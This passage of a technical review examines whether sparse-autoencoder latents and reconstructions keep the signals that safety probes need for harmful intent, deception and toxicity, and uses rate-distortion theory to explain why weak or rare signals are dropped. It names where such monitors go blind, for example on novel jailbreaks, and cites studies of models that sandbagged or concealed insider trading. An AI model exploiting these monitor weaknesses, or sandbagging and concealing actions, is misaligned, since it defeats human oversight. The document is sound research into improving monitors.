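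They found the opposite. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set properly, although chat fine-tuning improved it a good deal. They then tried probes with between 2 and 50 latents, chosen either by the difference in average strength between harmful and benign prompts or by a regression that drives most weights to zero, and the two methods gave similar results. Five latents closed most of the gap to the raw probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set and do almost perfectly on the ordinary test set. Out of distribution, these probes were clearly worse than the raw probe.

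The team offered several explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or people may define it too loosely for any dictionary to isolate.
- It may be simple, but the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary, so that the probe has to approximate them with whatever latents it has.
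- The dictionary may represent misleading cues just as cleanly as real ones, in which case choosing a few latents gives no protection.

The probe on the reconstructions $\hat{x}$ also got worse, and the complexity of harmful intent doesn't by itself explain that, because this probe isn't limited to a few latents. Missing or badly learned directions would explain the losses for both kinds of probe. The team guessed that there was a mixture of causes, which seems right, since a sparse code is likely to drop the components of a concept when they are many and weak.

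One experiment nearly isolates the effect of the latents from that of the reconstruction. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) trained two kinds of dictionary, each with 65,536 latents, on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. An ordinary encoder scores a latent by its dot product with the activation, so a long activation raises scores regardless of its direction. Their alternative scores a latent mostly by its angle to the activation. Both dictionaries explained 77% of the variance. The best single latent was 66.7% accurate in the ordinary dictionary and 81.3% in the alternative, on the same eight datasets as in the *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* test. With five latents, the gap shrank to 9.4 points. So dictionaries with the same overall reconstruction error can differ greatly in how easily a person could find a concept among their latents.

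The match in reconstruction is incomplete, though. On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the ordinary dictionary's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, which the overall figure doesn't show.

### 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether latents help probes on 113 binary classification datasets. Most have nothing to do with safety, such as those on whether a headline made the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan or whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the team repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B. The latent probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the classes.

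They concentrated on conditions in which a restricted probe ought to have an advantage:

- scarce data, with as few as two training examples;
- class imbalance, with positives making up between 5% and 95% of the data;
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped;
- distribution shift, on eight datasets whose test prompts were, for example, in another language.

With so many datasets, latent probes will win on some by luck. The team therefore tested whether having latent probes as an option leads to better results overall. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score from five standard methods on raw activations and recorded its test score. Then they added latent probes to the options and picked again. In normal conditions, they picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding latent probes also brought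 no meaningful improvement when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced.

This selection method requires trustworthy validation data, so the team compared latent probes directly with logistic regression on raw activations for label noise and distribution shift. The latent probes did no better with noisy labels and usually did worse under distribution shift.

A probe using one latent in the study detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the team translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The team had suspected that probes did worse under distribution shift because they relied on irrelevant latents, so they had a language model remove latents with unrelated descriptions. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the three datasets they examined, much less than the shift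 had lowered it. The relevant latents were narrower than their descriptions suggested. A safety latent that responds to English requests for weapons might have the same flaw, which an English test set wouldn't reveal.

These results measure how much worse probes do when they read only a few latents, so they can't show that the information is missing from the reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved when they read more latents and when the dictionary was less sparse, which suggests that the signals are spread over many latents. The total number of latents in the dictionary had little effect on the probes.

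One exception was a grammar dataset in which about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong. A single latent for ungrammatical text beat the raw probe on the mislabelled examples, presumably because it could not have learned the labelling errors. Latent probes also did better when they used more than the last token. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported that latents were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, using each latent's highest value over the whole prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latent probes beat raw probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. But the raw probes in that comparison still used only one token. Against raw probes that could also use every token, latent probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

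The same objection applies to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which reports that latents outperformed other methods on safety-related classification. Its latent probes used the whole dictionary and combined many tokens, but Kantamneni and colleagues point out that its raw probes read only one token.

Newer dictionaries haven't changed the result much. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from 2023 and 2024 and saw a slight upward trend, too small to distinguish from chance. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) reran the 113 datasets on Gemma-2-2B with a new design that uses the same directions to detect concepts and to rebuild the activation. The design clearly beat existing dictionaries on the probing tasks in *SAEBench*, but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

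The paper argues that improved dictionaries resolve the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues. This claim seems too strong, because the paper's probe on raw activations can use only a few of the activation's coordinates, which mean little individually. Kantamneni and colleagues let the raw probe use all of them.

### Deception and toxicity

The results for deception are similar to those for harmful intent. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, compared several probes on Llama-3.3-70B, including logistic regression on raw activations and probes on latents. The tests covered models that concealed insider trading or sandbagged. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports that logistic regression best separated deceptive responses from transcripts unrelated to deception. The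 methods performed more similarly at separating deceptive responses from honest ones.

The comparison with unrelated transcripts matters more for a monitor, because nearly all of its traffic has nothing to do with deception, and that traffic will produce most of the false alarms. The experiment tested latents, so it doesn't show whether a probe on the reconstruction would have done better.

Toxic language is much easier to detect. *Qwen-Scope* tested a rule that flags a text if any of a few latents responds to any token. The team chose the latents using 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean English texts, then tested the rule on another 1,000. In both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, the rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Using ten latents instead of one or two improved the results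 only a little.

The test doesn't include a probe on raw activations, so 0.90 could still be a substantial loss. But it is far better than DeepMind's trouble with single latents would suggest. Toxicity often shows in individual words, and the test texts came from the same collection as the training texts. Harmful intent, however, can depend on what the whole prompt asks for. For example, a violent request is harmful, but asking only to have the same sentence put in capital letters is not. Across these studies, a few latents did well when the property was visible in the wording and the test data resembled the training data, but worse when either condition failed. Attackers who write new jailbreaks deliberately make inputs that don't resemble the training data.

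### DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced with their results that their team would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority for now. They described the probing results as disheartening but said these alone did not justify the decision. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results from using dictionaries to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and the team thought a major advance would have produced clear successes by then.

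They didn't abandon the method. Latents had helped them clean their data, for example by showing that only the harmless prompts contained questions. This cleaning probably also improved the raw probe's results, since the probe would otherwise have learned the same false cue. They also recommended that future work focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on why dictionaries fail at practical tasks.

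The existing figure of 0.048 for the out-of-distribution loss comes from one layer of one model released in 2024. Google later released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026). Repeating the harmful-intent experiment on several of those models would show whether the loss shrinks with newer dictionaries or larger models.

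## Why does training for sparsity and reconstruction drop these signals?

The training loss penalizes squared reconstruction error and the number of active latents, regardless of how useful a signal is to a monitor. A simple model of this loss shows which signals even a perfectly trained dictionary would drop. But real training is far from perfect, and experiments on artificial data suggest that dictionaries miss many features for other reasons.

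### Weak signals

Suppose each activation is a sum of features, and every feature has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. The loss adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, as in JumpReLU. When a feature is present with strength $a$, leaving it out of the code adds $a^2$ to the squared error. Including it removes that error but costs $\lambda$. Including the feature therefore lowers the loss only if

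$$a^2 > \lambda .$$

With $\lambda = 2$, the dictionary drops a feature of strength $a = 1.2$, because $a^2 = 1.44$ is less than $\lambda$. That feature could still be an excellent sign of harm. If activations otherwise vary along its direction with a standard deviation of 0.3, harmful and benign examples are on average four standard deviations apart, and a probe on the raw activation has an AUROC of 0.998. On the reconstruction, the same probe performs at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5.

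The other training methods have thresholds too. L1 drops features weaker than $\lambda/2$ and reduces the strength of the rest by $\lambda/2$. Instead of using $\lambda$, TopK sets the threshold at the $k$-th strongest feature on each token, so it can keep a signal on a simple token and drop it on one with many stronger features. BatchTopK applies one threshold to a whole batch.

Training can also drop a strong signal that consists of many weak parts. If 200 features each point weakly towards harm, and any harmful prompt contains 16 of them at strength 1, those 16 have a combined squared size of 16. But a latent for one feature reduces the squared error by only 1, and a latent for the average direction of all 200 reduces it by only $16^2/200 = 1.28$, so a sparsity penalty of 2 outweighs either reduction. A probe along that average direction would still work well if there were little noise.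 If the same 16 features always occurred together, they would amount to one strong feature, and the dictionary would keep it.

### Rare signals and missing data

A dictionary also has a limited number of latents. If a feature occurs on a share $p$ of the training tokens, a latent for it lowers the average loss by

$$p\,(a^2 - \lambda),$$

and the best dictionary uses its latents for the features with the highest values. Take $\lambda = 2$ again. A threat feature with $a^2 = 25$ that occurs on one token in 10,000 is worth $0.0001 \times 23 = 0.0023$. A commonplace feature with $a^2 = 3$ that occurs on one token in 100 is worth $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. The commonplace feature gets the latent, although it barely exceeds the threshold.

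Leaving out the threat feature adds $p\,a^2 = 0.0025$ to the MSE. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations with an average length of 28, to match a layer of Pythia-160M, and features with typical strengths of 4 to 5. The squared length of such an activation is about 800, so the omission would raise the NMSE by about 0.000003, even though the dictionary would have lost the threat feature on every token where it occurred.

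Larger dictionaries have room for rarer features but may not learn them well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average training update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to $p$. With plain gradient descent, the threat feature would take 100 times as long to learn as the common one, even if each had its own latent. In the paper's idealised analysis, Adam, the optimiser in many dictionary recipes, reduces this ratio at best to its square root, 10. The paper's method divides the frequency out of the update. On artificial data with one latent per feature, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the existing designs tested, but it needs more computation.

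Sparse autoencoders trained on image models can miss rare concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for a latent that responds to birds with purple underparts, but none of the four images retrieved for this concept showed purple underparts. The paper attributes this to the dataset having too few photographs of such birds for the dictionary to learn a latent for them.

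In the formula, $p$ is the feature's frequency in the dictionary's training data, which may be very different from its frequency in the monitor's traffic. If a feature never occurs in training, a latent for it doesn't lower the loss, however strong the feature is. Ordinary web text presumably contains few examples of a model rigging its own tests. The dictionary may still preserve part of such a signal if the signal's direction overlaps with directions the dictionary has learned.

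### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make latents unreliable when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so a dictionary with separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would have to activate both on this word, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the direction for "short" also includes the direction for "starts with S", one latent gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only $\lambda$, and the "starts with S" latent stays off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They reproduced it with four artificial features, then found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested.

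In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S stayed off for the word "short". The latent for "short" was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the signal. A latent for harmful requests could likewise stay off whenever a more specific latent for explosives is on, and an auditor who watched only the general latent would miss those requests. The reconstruction would still contain the signal, so this absorption mainly harms people and probes that rely on a few latents.

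Absorption also seems to be a separate problem from rarity. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a remedy for absorption, compared the first-letter features for all 26 letters in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary. Rare letters such as Q and X had no more absorption than common ones, and absorption tended to be slightly lower for rarer letters.

### Encoders and the shape of concepts

Some concepts have shapes that a single latent can't isolate. With a ReLU encoder (which sets negative values to zero) or a JumpReLU encoder, each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the values of the other latents, which allows more flexible regions. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, even though some concepts occupy one dimension and others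 occupy dozens.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, tested these limits on clusters of artificial points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. A companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), lists role-playing narratives among the concepts that may need many dimensions, so this could matter for jailbreaks, many of which use role-play.

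Their remedy, SpaDE, gives each latent a point $w_i$ in activation space and computes the code from distances to these points:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\gamma\,\|x - w_i\|_2^2\big).$$

Sparsemax converts the scores into non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and sets the lowest ones to exactly zero. Only latents whose points lie close to $x$ are active, and the number of active latents can vary between tokens. The constant $\gamma$ controls how sparse the code is. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 score of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. Its latents were also the most specific to single concepts in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in an image model.

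However, Hindupur and colleagues studied only mutually exclusive concepts. A prompt can be harmful, in French and about chemistry at once, so SpaDE's results may not apply to safety monitoring.

Dictionaries do worse than probes even when flat boundaries suffice. Every feature in *SynthSAEBench* is a direction by construction. Logistic regression on the raw activations detected the 4,096 most frequent features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while latents from the best dictionary reached about 0.88. Logistic regression and latents both use flat boundaries, so a latent with the same weights and threshold as the regression would have done just as well. Much of this gap must therefore come from training rather than from limits on what the encoder can represent.

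### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Training can fail to find the right features even when they are neither weak nor rare. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each dictionary 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data. They compared each true feature with the closest latent direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

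In the first setting, all features were equally frequent. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (the last must also reconstruct activations from smaller subsets of its latents) explained about 67% of the variance. But only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent, and the other two designs also recovered almost none. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Neither rarity nor a shortage of latents can explain these failures. Many different sets of directions can apparently reconstruct the same data fairly well, and squared error doesn't single out the true one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents in every sample leaves less room for wrong solutions, but they didn't test this.

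In the second setting, frequencies ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. At these frequencies, the rarest half of the features account for less than 1% of all feature occurrences, so a dictionary could omit all 1,600 of them and lose less than 1% of the variance.

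The size of the failure may depend on how the dictionaries are trained. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same four designs on the *SynthSAEBench* data, their Matryoshka dictionaries matched the true features poorly, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.375. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's Matryoshka dictionary reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the same data.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with versions that they had partly fixed at random values. One had random decoder directions, and another had random encoder weights. A third, called "soft-frozen", could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160. Causal editing measures whether changing latents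 can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Accuracy, one latent | Accuracy, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

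The soft-frozen version's latents were also nearly as easy to describe in words as the trained version's, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. TopK's advantage on artificial data didn't carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions were competitive too.

The paper's claim that these baselines match trained dictionaries is too strong, because it relies on picking the best baseline separately for each measure. Across 30 comparisons on two models, the trained dictionary was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent accuracy in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The soft-frozen version can also learn a good deal, since a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Still, raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered single-latent accuracy only from 0.659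 to 0.637. With 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so a moderately accurate latent for deception would be weak evidence that the dictionary had learned deception.

### Which explanations fit the observed losses?

The DeepMind results on harmful intent are a rough test of these explanations, and they suggest that the shape of the encoder is an unlikely cause. A linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly in the raw activations, and Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, so a single latent could have used the probe's weights. Absorption could explain why probes on a few latents did badly, but it can't explain why probes on the reconstruction did worse than probes on the raw activations, because the reconstruction would still contain the absorbed direction.

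Researchers disagree about what the results from probes on a few latents mean. In an online discussion, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that such probes might not generalise much better than ordinary probes even with a perfect dictionary. One of the DeepMind authors answered that the large gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the dictionaries are poor. Marks's point seems right, but it doesn't explain why probes also do worse on the reconstruction, where they could use every direction.

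Missing training data partly explains why these signals are dropped. Smith and colleagues report that fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap between latent probes and raw probes. If rarity in the training data were the main remaining problem, adding the probe's own training prompts should have helped, but it didn't help significantly. The test isn't conclusive, because the fine-tuning was short, the results varied between runs, and the added prompts didn't include the jailbreaks from the out-of-distribution test.

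Weak signals would explain why the extra prompts didn't help. If $a^2$ is below $\lambda$, then $p\,(a^2 - \lambda)$ is negative at any frequency, so more examples can't make the feature worth a latent. This explanation also fits two other results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improve when dictionaries are less sparse, and DeepMind's probes needed about 20 latents to fit their training data. It could also explain why the loss appeared mainly out of distribution, if the dictionary dropped weak general signs of harm but kept stronger cues specific to the training prompts.

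This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured the strength of the harmful-intent features against the dictionary's threshold. The cause of the reward-hacking probe's loss is even less certain, since that dictionary came from a different version of the model and its training data may have included little relevant code. One could test the weak-signal explanation by training several dictionaries that differ only in $\lambda$ and measuring what share of a fixed probe's class gap each one keeps. If the explanation is right, the share kept should rise as $\lambda$ falls, and probes refitted on the reconstructions should recover their out-of-distribution performance.

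## What does rate-distortion theory say about keeping what a task needs?

A dictionary can use only a few latents for each token, and squared error determines which signals they represent. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that covers lossy compression, addresses the general problem. It gives the fewest bits needed to describe something to a required accuracy. Since the user chooses how to measure accuracy, the theory covers both rebuilding an activation and preserving the information a probe needs from it.

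### Shannon's function

Suppose a sender observes $X$ and transmits a message, and a receiver uses the message to produce an approximation $\hat{X}$. A distortion function $d(x,\hat{x})$ sets the penalty for each approximation. Claude Shannon defined the rate-distortion function as

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X}).$$

The rate-distortion function is the least mutual information between $X$ and $\hat{X}$ over all ways of producing $\hat{X}$ from $X$, including random ones, that keep the average distortion at or below $D$. Shannon proved that no code can achieve distortion $D$ with fewer bits per sample than this, and that codes for long blocks of samples can get arbitrarily close to it.

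Two standard cases have simple formulas. For a fair coin flip, with the share of wrong flips as the distortion,

$$R(D) = 1 - h_2(D), \qquad h_2(D) = -D\log_2 D - (1-D)\log_2(1-D).$$

Perfect accuracy requires 1 bit per flip, and a 50% error rate requires no bits, because the receiver can guess. For a normally distributed number with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error as the distortion, $R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$. Each extra bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter.

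### Counting a dictionary's bits

Mencattini and colleagues treat a dictionary's code as a message, with L0 as the rate and MSE as the distortion. The weights don't count towards the rate because the sender and receiver agree on them in advance. The paper adds a third quantity for how many concepts each latent mixes, which matters for interpretability. With $R$ as the rate and $D$ as the distortion, the usual training loss is $D + \lambda R$. This looks like the loss for most learned compressors, which is $R + \lambda D$ according to Harell, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) in *Rate-Distortion Theory in Coding for Machines and its Applications*.

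L0 is only a rough rate, though, because it counts latents and not bits. The receiver has to know which latents are active and how strong each one is. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper bound for a dictionary with $m$ latents:

$$\text{bits per token} \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 m).$$

Here $B$ is the number of bits for each strength after rounding. Without rounding, a single real number could carry unlimited information.

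For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, the bound is 1,405 bits. Sending the activation's 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is somewhat biased in the dictionary's favour, because its reconstruction misses 7% of the variance.

The extreme dictionary mentioned earlier has an L0 of 1 and one latent per possible activation. With GPT-2's vocabulary and texts of 128 tokens, specifying the active latent takes 1,999 bits. (The paper's figure is 13,993, seven times as much, but its own formula gives 2,006.) So the code with the lowest possible L0 needs more bits than the one that uses 65 latents.

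At the same L0, a larger dictionary requires more bits per token. By this formula, Deshpande's dictionaries, with about 31 active latents out of 16,384, require 651 bits per token. With 16 million latents, the same L0 would require about 960. The bound is also slightly higher than necessary, because the order in which the sender lists the latents doesn't matter. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) count the possible sets of active units instead. For 31 latents out of 16,384, this reduces the bits needed to identify the active ones from 434 to 321.

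Minimising L0 can even increase the number of bits. Suppose two features each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary with one latent per feature has an L0 of 0.2. A dictionary with three latents, one for each feature alone and one for both together, has an L0 of 0.19 and the same reconstruction. But encoding which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per token with two latents and 0.954 with three. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the three-latent version always has the lower L0 but needs fewer bits only when the features are correlated strongly enough.

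They also trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that had equal reconstruction error. The latents in the sparsest dictionary resembled whole digits from the dataset, and those in the densest were small dots. The dictionary with the shortest description had latents that were pen strokes, which many digits share.

Counting bits would therefore discourage some of the odd solutions that a low L0 encourages, but it wouldn't protect rare safety signals. An efficient code gives common symbols shorter codewords, using about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a symbol of probability $p$, as Yang, Mandt and Theis (2023) explain in *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression*. Activating a latent that is on for one token in 10,000 would take about 13 bits, compared with 7 for one that is on for one token in 100, so a penalty in bits would discourage using the rare latent more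 than L0 does. Protecting such a signal requires changing the distortion measure.

### Compressing for an unseen target

Different tasks tolerate different amounts of error. Fel and colleagues rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and ran fixed linear probes on the results. Performance at classifying images and outlining objects barely dropped until about 20% of the variance was lost. Depth estimation fell to 95% of its original accuracy when only about 10% was lost. This test still counts errors of the same size equally, whether or not they affect the task.

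In the indirect (or remote) rate-distortion problem, the distortion comes from the task itself. There is a target $Y$, such as whether a request is harmful. The encoder sees only the activation $X$, and the receiver has to predict $Y$. The minimum rate is

$$R_{\text{task}}(D) = \min_{p(\hat{y}\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(Y,\hat{Y})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{Y}).$$

*Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) attributes the problem to Dobrushin and Tsybakov. It looks harder than Shannon's, because the penalty depends on something the encoder never sees. But Witsenhausen showed that it reduces to an ordinary rate-distortion problem, as *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (2025) recounts. Define a new distortion between the activation and the prediction:

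$$\bar{d}(x,\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}[\,d(Y,\hat{y}) \mid X = x\,].$$

This is the penalty one should expect for predicting $\hat{y}$ when the activation is $x$. The receiver learns about $Y$ only through $X$, so averaging over $Y$ for each $x$ and then over $x$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\bar{d}(X,\hat{Y})\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,d(Y,\hat{Y})\,].$$

The constraint now involves only $X$ and $\hat{Y}$, so Shannon's theory applies with $\bar{d}$ in place of $d$. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, then $\bar{d}(x,\hat{y}) = 1 - P(Y=\hat{y}\mid X=x)$.

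Under this distortion, two activations that imply the same probability of harm are interchangeable, however far apart they lie. Errors also add less distortion on some inputs than on others. Furutanpey and Bunte (2026) give an example in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* where the probability that the target is 1 is 0.6 for one input and 0.9 for another. The best prediction is 1 for both. Predicting 0 instead raises the chance of error by 0.2 for the first input and by 0.8 for the second, so a code that can't always give the best prediction should depart from it on inputs like the first. No code can do better than the best prediction from $X$ itself, however many bits it uses.

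Running a probe on a dictionary's reconstruction is a cruder strategy, which Enttsel and Corlay (2026) call compress-and-estimate in *Model-Aware Rate-Distortion Limits for Task-Oriented Source Coding*. The dictionary compresses $X$ for squared error, and the probe then estimates $Y$ from the reconstruction. This uses bits on details unrelated to $Y$, and Enttsel and Corlay note that it is optimal only in the degenerate case where the target is $X$ itself. An advantage is that one can choose the task after compressing.

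The reverse strategy is to estimate $Y$ first and then compress the estimate, much as a monitor on $x$ does when it outputs only a verdict. This usually saves bits, but the verdict omits how certain the estimate was, so the code can't put its errors where they do the least harm. Enttsel and Corlay compare both strategies on a fair bit hidden in normally distributed noise and find that neither is optimal.

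### The information bottleneck

Most monitors compute a score or a probability before they give a verdict. To cover this case, let the receiver output probabilities $q$ for the possible values of $Y$, and use the log-loss $-\log_2 q(Y)$ as the distortion. If the message is $Z$, the best the receiver can do is report the true probabilities given $Z$. The average log-loss is then

$$H(Y\mid Z) = H(Y) - I(Y;Z),$$

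where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the target, or the log-loss of someone who knows only how common each value is. Compression can't change $H(Y)$, so a limit on the log-loss is a requirement that $Z$ contain enough information about $Y$. The indirect problem becomes

$$\min\, I(X;Z) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Y;Z) \ge I_0 .$$

This is the information bottleneck, which people usually write as minimising $I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$, where $\beta$ sets how much the target matters. Compression increases the log-loss by $I(Y;X) - I(Y;Z)$, which is the excess risk from the section on measurement, but without the restriction to linear probes.

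Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe the layers of a neural network as channels of limited capacity that have to compress their input while keeping what helps prediction. If that is right, an activation is already a compressed message, shaped by training to keep what is useful to the model. A dictionary then compresses the activation again, but to minimize squared error rather than to keep what is useful.

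The information bottleneck can still discard rare signals. If one token in 10,000 comes from a harmful request, the entropy of the label is only 0.0015 bits per token. Even a perfect code for harm can't reduce the average log-loss by more than that, so keeping the signal does little to improve a general-purpose compressor's objective unless $\beta$ is very large. On a dataset that is half harmful and half benign, the same label can reduce the loss by up to 1 bit, so whoever sets up the problem has to choose the mix of examples as well as the target.

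### Two worked examples

Suppose $X$ consists of two independent fair bits, and the monitor needs only one of them. Sending both without error takes 2 bits per sample, while sending only the relevant one takes 1. If errors on 11% of samples are acceptable, the rate-distortion formula for a fair bit gives $1 - h_2(0.11) \approx 0.5$ bits per sample.

A code can average half a bit per sample by spreading its bits over many samples. The obvious way is to send the relevant bit for every other sample and guess the rest, which gives 25% errors. Better codes for long blocks approach 11% at the same rate.

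The choice of distortion measure matters even in this small example. At 1 bit per sample, a code optimised for the task makes no errors in the relevant bit. If the distortion measure instead weights errors in both bits equally, the best code uses half a bit for each and gets the relevant bit wrong 11% of the time.

The second example resembles an activation more closely. It has two independent, normally distributed components, a large one with variance 16 and a small one with variance 1, and 2 bits to encode them both. Each bit used on a component cuts its squared error to a quarter. The first bit would reduce the large component's error from 16 to 4, and the second from 4 to 1. A bit used on the small component would reduce its error only from 1 to 0.25. To minimize plain squared error, both bits must therefore go to the large component, and the small one is lost entirely.

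Now suppose errors in the small component count 16 times as much, as they would if a target depended on four times its value. A first bit then reduces the weighted error by 12 on either component, and a second bit reduces it by only 3, so each component gets one bit.

| Loss | Bits for large and small | Error in large | Error in small | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain squared error | 2 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
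| Small component weighted by 16 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |

The weighted code keeps three quarters of the small component's variance, and a probe that reads this component goes from useless to fairly good. However, the total squared error rises from 2 to 4.25, and the NMSE rises from 0.12 to 0.25. Someone who compared the two codes by NMSE would choose the one that destroys the signal. A later section describes dictionary losses that use such weights.

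*Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (Miguet, Dupraz and Mary, 2026) works out the same contrast for two classes of normally distributed data. As the budget shrinks, a code for squared error first drops the components with the smallest variance, while a code for the class first drops those in which the gap between the class averages is smallest relative to the variation within each class. In one of the paper's test cases, four components separate the classes equally well, but a code for squared error drops three of them first because they have a variance of 0.31 each and the fourth has 1.25.

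They then tried neural networks on photographs from 100 classes. One network learned to compress the images for reconstruction, and a classifier took its code as input. As the rate rose, reconstruction kept improving, but the classifier's accuracy peaked at around 30 bits per image and then fell. Miguet and colleagues conclude that optimising for reconstruction tends to make the code harder for a standard classifier to learn from. A network trained on the classification loss instead stayed fairly close to the theoretical limit down to error rates of about 25%.

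This result resembles one in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, where the fine-tuned dictionary had better reconstruction but the same probe accuracy. But the decline here was found in small image networks with a dense code, so it is unclear whether a sparse dictionary would show it too.

### Adding more tasks

A safety team usually has several monitors. Furutanpey and Bunte extend the indirect problem to targets $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$, each with its own limit on the expected error:

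$$R(D_1,\dots,D_m) = \min\big\{\, I(X;\hat{Y}) \;:\; \mathbb{E}[d_q(Y_q,\hat{Y}_q)] \le D_q \text{ for every } q \,\big\},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ stands for all the predictions together. Separate limits are stricter than a limit on the average. With ten monitors, an average error of 5% could mean that nine are perfect and one is guessing.

Adding a task can raise the minimum rate, but often by less than the task would require alone. In one of their examples, a quantity takes the values 0 to 5 with equal probability. One monitor has to detect whether it is at least 2, and another whether it is at least 3. Separately, these take 0.92 bits and 1 bit, but together they take only 1.46 bits, because any value of at least 3 is also at least 2. Sending the quantity itself would take 2.58 bits. A code designed for several related monitors can therefore use far fewer bits than one that preserves everything.

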